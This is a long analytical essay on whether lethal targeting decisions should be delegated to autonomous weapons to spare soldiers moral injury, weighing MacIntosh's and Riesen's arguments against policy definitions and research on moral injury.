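# Delegating Lethal Decisions to a Machine Without a Conscience

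## Autonomous weapons and the proposal to delegate killing

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further action by a person. Philosophers, lawyers and diplomats have argued for more than a decade about whether armies may use such weapons at all. In *Fire and Forget*, the philosopher Duncan MacIntosh (2021) defended their use in thirteen kinds of situation. One of his arguments applies when saving many people requires killing a few, and killing them would traumatise the person who did it or harden that person in a way that makes later wrongdoing easier. He argued that it would then be better to leave the killing to a "morally discerning but morally conscienceless machine", meaning a device that can tell which killings are right and feels nothing about having carried them out.

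MacIntosh argues that killing harms the killer even when morality demands it, often through moral injury (lasting damage from having done, seen or allowed what one's own morals forbid), and that a machine suffers no such harm. An officer who passes a terrible decision to a human subordinate only shifts the burden to that person, but in his view nobody bears it if she passes the decision to a machine. He calls this moral offloading and considers it an advantage of delegating the decision to a machine.

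Critics dispute almost every part of the claim. Some doubt that anything can judge rightly without a conscience, or that the people who order and launch the machine would be unharmed. Others ask who would answer for the deaths, or argue that a person who arranges a killing ought to feel its weight and is shirking if they use a machine to avoid it. Some also worry about what happens to people who stop making such decisions.

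MacIntosh wrote his chapter largely in reply to two broader objections, which apply whenever no person makes the final decision to kill, whatever the motive for using the machine. Mary Ellen O'Connell, a legal scholar, argues that the moment before a weapon strikes is the last chance to reconsider, and that an army abdicates responsibility for the death if no human is involved at that moment. Peter Asaro, a philosopher, argues that public morality expects meaningful human control over weapons, and that the law should respect this expectation even before anyone has written it down. He also suspects that the dignity of the people killed requires that a human do the killing.

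MacIntosh answers the demand for human control by posing a choice between a bad human who would kill someone undeserving of death and a good robot that would kill only the deserving. He thinks anyone would pick the robot, so what matters is "meaningful moral control", meaning that the right thing happens, whoever or whatever brings it about. The example shows that human control is worth little when the human is wicked. But MacIntosh stipulates that the robot is good, and O'Connell could accept this and still ask how the person launching a robot is supposed to know whether it is a good one.

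His replies on dignity vary in strength. He argues that a village about to be overrun would be right to switch on its automatic sentry gun, even if death by machine is undignified. This is hard to deny, though a defender of dignity can accept it and say that emergencies outweigh many things. He also suggests that death by machine may be easier to bear, since the machine shows no contempt and there is nobody to plead with in vain. His weakest argument compares autonomous weapons to a drone that drops water to people dying of thirst in a desert, and asks why we should accept benefits from machines but not harms. One answer is that people are owed a justification for being harmed, but not for being given water.

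### What makes a weapon autonomous

The most common definition in these debates comes from the US Defense Department's 2012 Directive 3000.09. It covers any weapon that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The department replaced the directive in January 2023 with *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) but kept the definition, as Human Rights Watch (2023) noted. The wording may have changed since. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, required an update within 90 days, by 3 September 2026. It is unclear whether the department met that deadline.

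Under this definition, a weapon's category depends on who selects the target. A weapon is semi-autonomous if it engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A missile that homes in by itself on an aircraft the pilot has chosen is therefore semi-autonomous, even if no one controls it after launch. The Pentagon puts "fire and forget" homing munitions in that category, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). MacIntosh uses the same phrase for fully autonomous weapons, so his title can mislead readers who are used to the Pentagon's terms.

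Much of the literature instead uses the term "loop" for the cycle of observing, deciding and acting that ends in an attack. With a person *in* the loop, the weapon fires only if she approves. With a person *on* the loop, it fires unless she stops it. When people are *out of* the loop, the machine runs the whole cycle with nobody there to approve or veto the attack. The two sets of terms correspond only roughly. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, published in July 2026, matches "in the loop" to semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" to what the Pentagon calls operator-supervised autonomous weapons. A weapon with a supervisor is therefore still an autonomous weapon, which people reassured by the phrase "on the loop" tend to overlook.

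Aegis, the US Navy's shipboard air-defence system, is the usual example of a person on the loop. In its automatic mode it tracks incoming aircraft and missiles and fires at those that meet criteria the crew have set, while the crew watch and can halt it. MacIntosh describes a very similar system guarding an aircraft carrier. It would shoot at anything that appears on radar, giving priority to objects that are large, fast and close and that fail to answer a civilian transponder query. The Israeli Harpy drone is more autonomous. It searches an area for enemy radar emissions and destroys the source without an operator approving the particular radar. Just Security considers it arguably an autonomous weapon on the Pentagon's definition, which would mean such weapons have existed since at least the early 1990s.

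Whether a weapon counts as autonomous also depends on how its owners use it. The American company Anduril's Altius drone can recognise and track targets, coordinate with other Altius drones and complete a mission alone, and the company has marketed it as having an operator on the loop. But Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision on each target. Just Security interprets this to mean that the drone is capable of autonomy but is being used as a semi-autonomous weapon. A change in standing orders could reverse that without any change to the hardware.

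American policy does not require a person in the loop, although many people believe it does. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the think tank CSIS in 2022, points out that the phrase appears nowhere in the policy, which puts proposed autonomous weapons through a demanding senior review but does not ban them. In *Conscientious Centaurs* (2025), a study of how such weapons may affect the people who use them, US Navy officer Jonathan Alexander reads the directive as currently keeping people in or on the loop. That reading is probably too strong, because the directive requires only that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". American diplomats said in 2016 that this wording was deliberately vague because the right level varies with the circumstances.

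Congress may make the standard more precise. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Xiaodon Liang, 2026) describes a draft that a Senate committee approved in June 2026. It would require that operators be able to supervise a weapon, stop its attack and take manual control, and that the system record how it selected targets. Its passage is uncertain. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (KJZZ, 2026) suggests that current practice is inconsistent. Congressional auditors asked officials on ten of the Pentagon's 300-odd AI projects about its guidelines, and officials on three of the ten did not know whether anyone would monitor their systems continuously after deployment.

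### Handing over the act and handing over the decision

MacIntosh distinguishes two degrees to which a person can leave the loop. The person may decide that someone has to die and let a machine do the killing, or may hand over "the very decision of whether someone has to die" to a machine with a program so sophisticated that it amounts to a moral agent in its own right. The machine has lethal decision authority, the power to decide whether and whom to kill, only in the second case.

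Many weapons that are autonomous in the Pentagon's sense have no discretion over killing. The Harpy drone picks one radar out of several, but people decided before the launch to destroy enemy radars in that area, even if that killed anyone standing beside them. The drone looks for a target that fits a description and cannot decide that destroying a particular radar is not worth a life.

The boundary is less clear than the two examples suggest, because a person can decide that someone must die without deciding who. An article in Just Security describes a hypothetical brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a formation of tanks spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. If the drones then search the area for single tanks that may or may not have belonged to the formation, it is unclear whether they are still carrying out the brigade's decision.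 Each extra inference shifts more of the decision to the software, and this can happen without anyone choosing to delegate it.

Conversely, a person can be in the loop without having any real authority. MacIntosh points to operators whose role is defined "so algorithmically" that they decide nothing, though they carry the guilt for the deaths that follow. Letting a machine do the job could spare them that guilt. This is quite a persuasive argument for automating a role that involves no decisions, but it doesn't support handing over decisions that a person really does make. Those are the decisions on which a machine would have to show discernment.

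He offers a precedent for that larger step. Commanders already delegate life and death to subordinates who apply their own detailed criteria, so the commander cannot say in advance who will die, how, or when. He defends the practice as a military necessity and as a way of spreading the moral burden, since commanders who had to make every such choice themselves would succumb to moral fatigue. The precedent shows that lethal decision authority can move down a chain of command without scandal. But the subordinate is a person with a conscience, which may be partly why armies trust him with that authority.

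The two degrees of delegation also differ in how much relief they could bring. A commander who orders a death has still chosen it, even if a machine carries it out. If her pain comes from having chosen, only delegating the choice could remove it, and she would still have to decide to switch the machine on. The argument from conscience is therefore a stronger argument for the more radical degree of delegation.

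### The rules the decision-maker would have to apply

Anyone who decides on an attack in war must apply three rules. Distinction requires attackers to tell military targets from civilians and to aim only at the military ones. Necessity allows only the force that a legitimate military purpose requires. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

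MacIntosh expects the person who activates an autonomous weapon to respect all three, but he states them more loosely than the law does. He describes distinction as targeting combatants before civilians. That wording would allow a machine to attack civilians once no combatants were left, which he surely does not intend. His version of proportionality weighs all the violence of an attack against the value of the objective, whereas the legal rule concerns harm to civilians. He also asks for attention to who is *morally* liable to harm, which the law of war does not require. A conscript on the wrong side, for example, may be a lawful target without deserving to die.

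With a weapon like Harpy, people do this weighing before launch, when they choose the area and the time. A machine with lethal decision authority would have to do the weighing itself and repeat it whenever the situation changed.

### Where things stand in late 2026

Evidence that weapons choose their own targets in combat is thin and mostly second-hand. Ukrainian intelligence described the V2U, an attack drone that Russia deployed in February 2025, as autonomous, and Just Security cites reports that it can find, select and strike a target without an operator. A 2021 UN report led some analysts to say the same of the Turkish Kargu-2 in Libya, but its manufacturer disputes this. In other reported operations, a person is still involved in the choice. When Ukrainian drones struck airfields deep inside Russia in June 2025, operators selected the target groups on their screens, and onboard software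 could carry on if the radio link failed. Just Security infers that the United States authorises no fully autonomous offensive weapons, though the Pentagon has not said so directly. The Pentagon plans to have an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. No treaty deals specifically with these weapons. The 128 parties to the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, who decide by consensus, met in Geneva in November 2026. Around a hundred countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The conference gave a group of government experts two years to draft an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous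 weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

MacIntosh's argument concerns a hypothetical machine that has moral discernment but no conscience, and no army is known to have fielded one. The weapons described above have no conscience, but nothing in the reports suggests that they have moral discernment either; they find and strike what their sensors and software pick out. MacIntosh writes of the "hope" that the discerning machine would choose rightly. His argument is therefore conditional, and anyone who uses it to defend an existing drone must first show that the drone judges well. He argues separately that, in an emergency, an army could field a machine that is still learning to judge, because later copies would then make better decisions. But that machine is not yet discerning, and an officer who let it choose whom to kill would have to think about its mistakes.

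## What moral injury is, and three kinds of moral harm

The harm MacIntosh wants to spare soldiers is mostly moral injury. Jonathan Shay, a psychiatrist who treated Vietnam veterans, introduced the term in 1994 because he thought post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) didn't explain what was wrong with many of his patients.

On Shay's definition, moral injury occurs when much is at stake and a person with legitimate authority betrays "what's right". The psychologist Brett Litz and six co-authors later offered a broader definition in *Moral injury and moral repair in war veterans* (2009). It covers "acts that transgress deeply held moral beliefs and expectations", whether a person commits them, fails to prevent them, witnesses them or learns about them.

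Some events fit both definitions. A veteran quoted in *The prevalence and long-term effects of PTSD and moral injury*, a study of Swedish troops, recalled commanders who refused to let a helicopter collect a badly wounded civilian woman. Shay would call that a betrayal by people in authority, and Litz would also count it as something the veteran saw and could not prevent. But if a soldier shoots a driver at a checkpoint and then learns he was a harmless civilian, only Litz's definition applies, because nobody in authority has betrayed the soldier. The same is true of the soldier in MacIntosh's argument, who kills because morality requires it. The debate about delegation therefore relies on Litz's broader definition.

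That definition describes events that *may* injure someone, although many writers, including Alexander, quote it as a definition of the injury itself. Whether an event qualifies depends on the standards of the person who lives through it. A lawful killing that a soldier's commanders praise can still qualify if it contradicts her beliefs about how people should behave. Litz and colleagues thought this conflict might arise late, once a soldier had gone home and left behind the military culture in which killing was normal.

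### Fear, guilt and fatigue

PTSD is mainly a disorder of fear. In a 2014 passage that Alexander quotes, Shay wrote that PTSD describes well how people keep acting as if others were trying to kill them after the danger has passed. A veteran with PTSD may jump at a slammed door, while one with moral injury may feel safe but think she doesn't deserve to be. The clinical researchers Sonya Norman and Shira Maguen associate PTSD with startle reactions and flashbacks, and moral injury with sorrow, regret, shame and alienation, though they find guilt and loss of trust in both. Early studies of Vietnam veterans give this contrast some support. Those who reported taking part in or seeing atrocities tended to have intrusive memories and avoid reminders, but were not especially jumpy or watchful.

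The contrast is also partly due to changes in the official definition of PTSD. The first version listed guilt about "behavior required for survival" as a symptom. According to Litz and colleagues, clinicians paid much less attention to moral conflict after a revision of the diagnostic manual and concentrated on threats to life.

Ordinary guilt is about a particular act, and often leads people to make amends. Litz and his colleagues proposed a way it can turn into shame. A soldier does something that clashes with her beliefs and has to explain it to herself. If she puts it down to the war and the pressure of the moment, the conflict eases. If she decides that it shows what kind of person she is and always will be, she feels ashamed of her whole self. She then withdraws from the friends and family who might have persuaded her otherwise, and the longer she stays away, the surer she becomes that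 nobody could forgive her. The model was preliminary, as they acknowledged, but it explains why two people can do the same thing and only one of them suffers for years.

Moral fatigue is another kind of moral harm. MacIntosh (2015), in *PTSD Weaponized; a Theory of Moral Injury*, an early draft of a later chapter, uses the term for the exhaustion of people who repeatedly have to make morally difficult decisions. His example is an official distributing food in a famine, who feeds the hungriest first and has none left for the slightly less hungry. She does nothing wrong, and may not think she has, but the decisions still exhaust her. MacIntosh sometimes treats fatigue as a form of moral injury. It seems better to separate them, because rest or a lighter workload might cure the official but would do little for someone who believes she is a murderer.

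### How common it is

For years researchers mostly studied moral injury with a questionnaire called the Moral Injury Events Scale. It asks whether people have done or seen things that violated their morals, and how much some of those things troubled them. Many researchers then treated the scores as a measure of injury, a mistake that Litz (2025), in *Moral injury*, says makes their findings hard to interpret. Far fewer soldiers are injured than are exposed to such events. *Prevalence of occupational moral injury and post-traumatic embitterment disorder*, which pools results from many studies, estimates that 59% of people in the armed forces have been exposed to at least one.

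Two newer questionnaires measure what happens afterwards. For the Moral Injury Outcome Scale, Litz and an international group conducted about 150 interviews with serving soldiers and veterans in five countries and with therapists who treated them. Respondents think of their worst event and rate 14 statements about its effects from 0 to 4. Half the statements concern shame and half concern loss of trust in others. The Moral Injury and Distress Scale has 18 items, also rated from 0 to 4, and a total of 27 or more counts as probable moral injury.

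Litz, Walker and colleagues (2025) report the largest American survey to use the first of these in *The prevalence of moral distress and moral injury among U.S. veterans*. They questioned a nationally representative sample of 3,002 veterans in November 2023. About 45% reported a potentially injurious event. Of the whole sample, 5.9% scored high enough to count as having moral injury, which would mean roughly 955,000 veterans nationally, and another 4.1% had a milder form that the researchers call moral distress. But the events did not have to come from military service, so the figures include people whose worst memory is of a divorce or a civilian job. Only 14% of those who reported an event named something they themselves had done or failed to do as the worst. The others had seen or suffered somebody else's wrongdoing, which handing their own killing over to a machine would not have prevented.

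The second scale produced a similar result. Griffin, Maguen and colleagues (2025), in *Moral injury is independently associated with suicidal ideation and suicide attempt*, used a 2021 survey of 1,232 people, including 401 combat veterans. Just under half of the combat veterans reported a morally challenging event, and 6.5% had probable moral injury, compared with 7.3% of healthcare workers. In the Swedish study, only 8 of the 504 veterans who reported such an event on deployment reached the cut-off. That study used a different threshold, and its veterans no doubt had different deployments, so the American figures may not hold for other armies.

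These percentages also depend on where researchers draw the line. There is no agreed clinical interview for diagnosing moral injury, so Litz and his colleagues set their threshold statistically, at one and a half standard deviations above the average. They then checked whether people above it were worse off in other ways, and found that they were, by a wide margin. Still, a threshold of this kind will nearly always put a few per cent of people above it. The 5.9% is a reasonable estimate of how many veterans are doing badly after a moral shock, but it is less certain than a count of injuries that doctors can diagnose directly, such as broken legs.

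One study outside the military suggests that moral injury is more closely linked to acting against one's own moral code than to witnessing wrongdoing. In *Moral injury in animal care workers*, McNally (2026) gave the Moral Injury Outcome Scale to 291 people in animal shelters, veterinary practices and similar jobs, where decisions about putting animals down are routine. Of those who said they had acted against their own moral code, 31.8% met the threshold for moral injury, compared with 12.0% of the rest. Witnessing or suffering from wrongdoing made no significant difference. McNally recruited through social media and professional networks, so the sample may over-represent people who were already unhappy.

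### What killing does to soldiers

Killing is common enough in war for this to matter. In a 2003 survey of American soldiers and Marines that Litz and colleagues cite, 32% said they had been directly responsible for the death of an enemy combatant, and 20% for the death of a non-combatant.

Rachel MacNair found that Vietnam veterans who had killed in light combat had more PTSD symptoms than those who had seen heavy combat and killed nobody, even though heavy combat ought to be more frightening. Maguen and her colleagues studied 2,797 soldiers who were routinely screened for health problems after returning from Iraq in 2005 and 2006. About 40% had killed someone or believed that their actions had led to a death. Killing predicted PTSD symptoms, alcohol abuse, anger and relationship problems even after the researchers adjusted for combat exposure. Another study, which Griffin and colleagues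 cite, found that veterans who had killed had nearly double the rate of suicidal thoughts, after adjustment for PTSD, depression, substance use and general combat.

The Iraq study adjusted for combat exposure fairly crudely. According to *Disarming Ex-Combatants' Minds*, a paper on the reintegration of former fighters in Colombia, Maguen's team measured exposure with three questions: whether the soldier had been wounded, had seen dead bodies, and had watched someone being killed. Two soldiers could give the same answers despite very different experiences of combat. Those who killed probably spent more time in the worst places, so some of the apparent effect of killing may come from that exposure. The study also grouped soldiers who had shot someone with soldiers who only had reason to believe their actions had caused a death.

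*Posttraumatic stress disorder according to DSM-5 and DSM-IV diagnostic criteria*, a small study from the Congo, gives a clearer effect size. The researchers interviewed 95 former fighters, 18 of whom named violence they had committed as the most stressful event of their lives. Those 18 had an average PTSD score of 24.2, against 16.2 for the other 77, a gap of about three quarters of a standard deviation. Thirteen of the 18 (72%) met the criteria for PTSD, compared with 34 of the 77 (44%). But the researchers grouped the fighters by what still distressed them most, so the larger group presumably included many men who had killed and felt fine about it.

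Guilt seems to explain part of the link. Kris Henning and Christopher Frueh found that veterans' guilt about what they had done or failed to do in combat accounted for 30% of the variance in intrusive memories and avoidance. Once they controlled for guilt, the amount of combat no longer predicted those symptoms. In an analysis of 1,248 male Vietnam veterans, Brian Marx and colleagues found that guilt partly explained why exposure to atrocities was associated with PTSD and depression.

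This supports MacIntosh's premise only partly. His argument requires that even justified killing be harmful, and hardly any studies separate justified killings from unjustified ones. Litz and colleagues come closest by distinguishing atrocities from killing that the soldier's role prescribes, and both are associated with PTSD. But a prescribed killing can take place in an unjust war, or the soldier may privately think that the person did not need to die. The injury from clearly justified killings might therefore be smaller than the averages suggest.

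### Whether it is a separate condition

Almost all of this evidence comes from questionnaires that people filled in once. Litz points out that people's current feelings affect how they remember events. When researchers asked people about the same traumatic events on two occasions, the answers often changed along with the severity of their symptoms. Someone in despair may remember more of her past as wrongdoing, in which case her distress has partly produced her report of the event. Litz also thinks enthusiasm for the concept far exceeds knowledge about it. He counted 2,569 publications with "moral injury" in the title since 2009, of which only 331 were peer-reviewed empirical studies.

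Litz's own position is somewhat unclear. In that review he writes that, even on a generous reading, the existing research does not establish moral injury as a distinct construct, and might only describe general distress after a particular kind of bad experience. Yet he also thinks the concept clearly adds something. A few months later, in the survey of veterans, Litz and colleagues called moral injury "a distinct psychosocial syndrome".

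Moral injury often occurs alongside PTSD or depression, which helps explain why people disagree about whether it is a separate condition. The Moral Injury Outcome Scale leaves out content that overlaps with either one. Even so, veterans who scored above its threshold averaged 41.6 on a standard PTSD checklist (the usual cut-off is 33) and 16.3 on a depression questionnaire (the usual cut-off is 10). *The role of measurement in moral injury care* (Griffin, Warner and colleagues, 2026) reports that 33 people in a sample of 645 had severe symptoms of moral injury. Only three of the 33 had normal scores for both PTSD and depression, so moral injury without either seems to exist but is rare.

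The best evidence on the other side concerns suicide. In the 2025 study by Griffin and colleagues, people with probable moral injury had 3.4 times the odds of recent suicidal thoughts, after adjustment for PTSD, depression, occupation and demographic factors, so the scale seems to measure something that the usual diagnoses miss. They also had 6.2 times the odds of having ever attempted suicide, but this figure is weaker evidence because some of the attempts may have come before the moral injury. The survey measured moral injury over the past month and suicide attempts over a lifetime.

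The American Psychiatric Association's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders (DSM-5-TR)* does not list moral injury as a disorder. In September 2025 the association widened an existing category, "Religious or Spiritual Problem", to "Moral, Religious, or Spiritual Problem". Mattson, VanderWeele and colleagues (2025) say in *Moral, Religious, or Spiritual Problem* that the category may cover moral injury. It is in a chapter on conditions that may deserve a clinician's attention but are not mental disorders (Psychiatric Times, *Moral injuries make the DSM-5 and nurses get a shout out*). Harvard's Human Flourishing Program (2025), which campaigned for the change, announced it under the headline "DSM recognizes moral injury", which is true in a weak sense. The association updates the manual every September, so this may have changed since.

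For the argument about machines, the cause of a soldier's injury matters more than the diagnosis. A soldier who develops ordinary PTSD because she killed someone has still been harmed by killing. But if her PTSD came mainly from fear for her own life, having a machine do the killing would help her only if it also took her out of danger.

### Damage, character and blame

"Moral harm" to a soldier can mean psychological damage, which the questionnaires try to measure. It can mean that her character worsens, so that she becomes crueller or more careless of other people's lives. Or it can mean culpability, that she now deserves blame for what she did. Writers on moral injury tend to combine the first two. Griffin (2019) reports in *Moral injury* that Shay came to describe moral injury as a character wound. MacIntosh lists "moral callousing" beside depression as a form the injury can take.

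Suppose a soldier is guarding a field hospital at night when a man with a rifle gets through the fence and runs towards the ward. She has no other way to stop him, so she shoots him dead. Unless killing is always wrong, she was right to shoot him and is not culpable. A year later she barely sleeps, avoids everyone she served with and is sure that she is a murderer. She is badly damaged, and either of the newer questionnaires would probably show it. MacIntosh (2023), in *Posttraumatic Stress Disorder Weaponized*, attributes injuries like hers to "mistaken moral self-evaluation". Other philosophers dispute this, but her suffering is real even if her guilt is a mistake.

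It is harder to tell whether her character is worse. Perhaps she now sees threats everywhere and cares less about who gets shot, so that next time she would kill a man whom a shout would have stopped. She would then be coarsened as well as damaged. But her torment might equally show that her character is sound, and she might become more careful with a weapon. Treatment could also ease the damage without improving her character, since a drug that let her sleep would not necessarily make her slower to shoot.

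She was not culpable, so a machine could not have spared her culpability. The same is true whenever the killing really is required, so MacIntosh's argument has to rest on the other two harms, damage and coarsening. The evidence for damage is far stronger than the evidence for coarsening.

A soldier might shoot a prisoner because guarding him is a nuisance, and sleep well afterwards. He is culpable but, as far as anyone can measure, undamaged. Respondents to the Moral Injury Outcome Scale normally answer the symptom questions only if they report an event that went against their moral code, and he doesn't think the killing did. MacIntosh himself lists mercenaries, thrill-seekers and narcissists among the people least likely to suffer moral injury. The killing may have made this man worse, or he may already have been like this when he enlisted. Some fighters come to enjoy violence, and *Combat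 high or traumatic stress* reports that violent offending was associated with that enjoyment, not with symptoms of trauma.

A low rate of moral injury is therefore poor evidence that an army kills only when it should. Replacing the second soldier with a machine that judged well would not have improved his peace of mind, but it would have saved the prisoner's life.

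## The argument for sparing the soldier's conscience

MacIntosh's argument is about soldiers like the guard at the field hospital, who kill rightly and suffer for it. He makes it in a few paragraphs of *Fire and Forget* and doesn't number his premises, but it has five steps:

1. Morality requires killing some people to save many others.
2. Killing them would traumatise or coarsen any person who did it.
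3. A machine would choose at least as well as she would.
4. The machine would come to no harm.
5. So the machine should do the killing.

MacIntosh assumes without argument that the killing is required. He adds that a soldier damaged by killing finds it harder to fulfil her later duties to others and to herself, so others also benefit if a machine takes her place.

The conclusion follows only if delegation harms nobody else and nothing else is wrong with it. In his 2015 draft, MacIntosh conceded that people must program the weapons and order them into battle, and that these people may face guilt of their own.

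The argument also leaves unclear what the machine is supposed to decide. If people already know exactly who must die, they have no decision left to hand over, but if they don't know, they can't be sure in advance that the machine's killings will be required. The argument fits best where people know they must attack a group but have no good way of choosing among its members.

MacIntosh imagines someone who has to stop a few people in a room in order to save many others. She could throw in a grenade, which would kill some of them, maim some and lightly injure the rest. Or she could run round the room at superhuman speed with a sack of shrapnel, deciding which piece to push into whom, and cause exactly the same injuries. MacIntosh thinks pushing in the shrapnel by hand is morally worse. It would certainly be worse for her, since she would have to make one arbitrary choice after another about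 people who are morally alike. For a large open area, which a grenade can't cover, MacIntosh would send an autonomous weapon to attack whatever targets it came across. A person would then make only one questionable decision, to send it.

But this machine needs no moral discernment, because a lottery would do as well. MacIntosh accepts that this changes if the targets differ. If one is a psychopath, another is a father and a third is unlikely to hurt anyone again, he would kill the psychopath and only injure the others. A machine would need discernment to do that, as well as knowledge about strangers that soldiers rarely have.

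### Weighing a conscience against a life

MacIntosh assumes that whoever activates the weapon is rational, has morally approvable goals and maximises "moral expected utility". For each option, that person multiplies the moral value of every possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. They pick the option with the highest total, using the best information they have at the time. Damage to a soldier's conscience counts as one of the bad outcomes.

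On this view, a maximiser would accept a machine that judges slightly worse than a person if using it prevented enough suffering. In a footnote, MacIntosh says something similar about commanders. He thinks a commander is to blame if she deliberately gives authority to someone she knows is likely to commit an atrocity, or to a highly unpredictable machine. But she may delegate to a person who might lose his mind, or to a machine that might have a dangerous flaw, if the chance of disaster is very small compared with the moral gain.

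Suppose, for illustration, that one killing in ten leaves a soldier with a moral injury, and that such an injury is a twentieth as bad as a wrongful death. Delegation then prevents harm worth one two-hundredth of a wrongful death per killing, so the benefit would disappear if the machine made one more fatal mistake in every 200 killings than the soldier would. If the injury were half as bad as a death, it would take one more mistake in every 20. Unless moral injuries are both very common and very bad, sparing the soldier's conscience matters to the choice only when the soldier and the machine judge about equally well.

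Many people would refuse to weigh soldiers' relief against wrongful deaths, because doing so implies that enough spared consciences could justify killing someone wrongly. The victim could reasonably object that other people's peace of mind was not worth her life. *Just War and Robots' Killings* (Simpson and Müller, 2015) defends autonomous weapons by asking whether they redistribute risk fairly, rather than by adding up harms. By that standard, it would matter a great deal if soldiers got the relief while civilians bore the extra mistakes.

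MacIntosh's analogy with commanders who delegate to subordinates also fits the idea of a tie-breaker. He says that armies leave detailed decisions to the people closest to the battle. Those people usually know more about what is happening, and the commander's relief is a bonus. We would think badly of a commander who handed a decision to someone who knew less than she did in order to ease her conscience. The analogy supports delegating to a machine that judges well, but gives little support to delegating only for relief.

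### The firing squad and the executioner

Members of a firing squad shoot together so that nobody knows who fired the fatal shot. MacIntosh imagines a squad of drone operators who each launch an autonomous drone at the same target. If they could follow their drones and recall them, each could work out whether his own was likely to kill the target. The operator whose drone was in front might pull it back, which would put someone else's in front, and so on. The strike might never happen, or the last operator might realise too late and bear the guilt alone. MacIntosh concludes that the operators should not use the chance to recall their drones.

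That gives up a safeguard to protect the operators' feelings. If a school bus stopped beside the target, somebody ought to call off the attack, and MacIntosh himself accepts that discovering that many more people will die is a reason to reconsider. It would be better to have someone outside the squad watch the target, with the power to recall all the drones at once. Neither that person nor the operators would need to know whose drone was in front.

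In discussing dignity, MacIntosh suggests that people who do monstrous things may lose any right to die at human hands, perhaps as a fitting penalty, or perhaps because killing them would burden a decent person too much. If a robot carried out the execution, no human executioner would have to "soil their hands". A court has already chosen who will die, so the robot needs no discernment. But it is much less obvious that morality requires the killing, because the prisoner is already in custody and many people think no execution is ever required.

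The remark about soiled hands is also odd coming from MacIntosh, who thinks guilt is a mistake when the killing was right. If the execution is right, the executioner has nothing to feel guilty about, although he may still have nightmares.

### Moral control and the sturdier soldier

MacIntosh is willing to take people out of these decisions because he thinks moral control matters more than human control. In the 2015 draft, while defending the use of emotion-numbing drugs on human soldiers, he asked for "killers whose killing is precisely under the control of morality", who would kill everyone morality requires them to kill and nobody else. In the same passage he argued that if a required killing would drive one person to suicide but not another, the second person should do it. Giving the task to a machine that feels nothing takes that principle to its extreme.

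But the principle also applies to people who cope well. MacIntosh suggests that some people resist moral injury for healthy reasons. They may be practised at forgiveness, quick to see that what they did was justified, or secure because they were well loved as children. If an army can send a soldier like that, and she judges well, it doesn't need a machine to prevent moral injury. In his 2023 chapter, MacIntosh defends offloading to "persons and devices" that are less prone to misplaced guilt, as well as using drugs and training in self-forgiveness. The machine should therefore be compared with the available soldier least prone to moral injury, after whatever training helps. But an army can't always choose who is on guard when the man gets through the fence, so some case for a machine remains.

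### Riesen's argument from risk

The philosopher Erich Riesen reaches a similar conclusion without imagining a machine that can make moral judgments. He made the argument in *The Moral Case for the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) and summarised it in *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* on the American Philosophical Association's blog.

He starts from the Principle of Unnecessary Risk, which Bradley Strawser, a philosopher at the US Naval Postgraduate School, proposed in 2010 to defend remotely piloted drones. Other things being equal, a person who orders someone else to achieve a good goal must not choose a means that exposes them to potentially lethal risk, unless the risk helps to achieve the goal in a way that no safer means could. The means must also not violate justice or make the world worse. Strawser concludes that a military acting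 justly must use drones instead of piloted aircraft if this causes no significant loss of capability.

Riesen extends the principle to "moral, psychological, and lethal risk". Psychological risk includes depression, anxiety, PTSD and feelings of guilt. He uses "moral risk" chiefly to mean the risk of becoming culpable. The extension to psychological risk is hard to reject. Olsthoorn (2022) points out in *Killing from a Safe Distance* that drone pilots may suffer from PTSD and moral injury although the enemy can't reach them. If an army knowingly drove its pilots to despair when a harmless method would have worked as well, it would be treating them badly even if none of them died.

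Riesen argues that autonomous weapons would reduce these risks more than any other feasible method. He concludes that states ought to deploy such weapons once they obey the laws of war as well as the average system with a human in the loop. He presents this as a strong reason against banning their development, though one that other reasons could outweigh. Strawser thinks they do. Riesen replies that anyone who accepts Strawser's case for drones should accept the extension too.

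Riesen doesn't give enough support for the claim that nothing else would work as well. Training, treatment and better selection of soldiers might achieve much of the same reduction, and MacIntosh defends several such methods.

Riesen also claims much less for his weapons than MacIntosh does for his machine. He denies that they are moral agents. They carry out judgments that people made beforehand, such as what counts as surrender or how many civilian deaths are acceptable, and he thinks only testing can show whether they do so reliably. His argument also covers culpable mistakes, whereas the soldier in MacIntosh's argument has done nothing wrong.

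### The commander and the panel

To show that moral risk matters, Riesen imagines that the United States, fighting a just war, finds a high-level terrorist in a house with two other important targets and three civilians. The only possible attack is a drone strike, which would not endanger American troops. Nobody could track the terrorists once they left, but there is no reason to think they are an active threat. Either a senior commander could decide alone, or a panel of four military ethicists, three civilians and four commanders could hear the case and decide by simple majority in a blind vote.

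Riesen assumes that the commander and the panel are equally likely to be right. He then supposes that both would order the strike and both would be wrong, because the targets were not important enough to justify killing three civilians. Whoever made the decision is culpable, and Riesen thinks it is better to spread that culpability over eleven people than to put it all on one.

Riesen compares culpability with pain to answer the possible objection that the total culpability is the same either way. He thinks it is better for 100 people to feel one unit of pain each than for one person to feel 100 units, because the badness of pain grows faster than its intensity. He proposes that culpability's badness for a person likewise grows faster than the amount she has, while the total badness grows only in proportion to the number of people who have it.

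He gives no formula, so these figures are only an illustration. Suppose badness is the square of culpability and the wrongful strike carries 11 units of culpability. If the commander bears all 11, the badness is 11 × 11, or 121. If each of the 11 panel members bears one unit, the badness is 1 for each and 11 in total, so the panel looks eleven times better.

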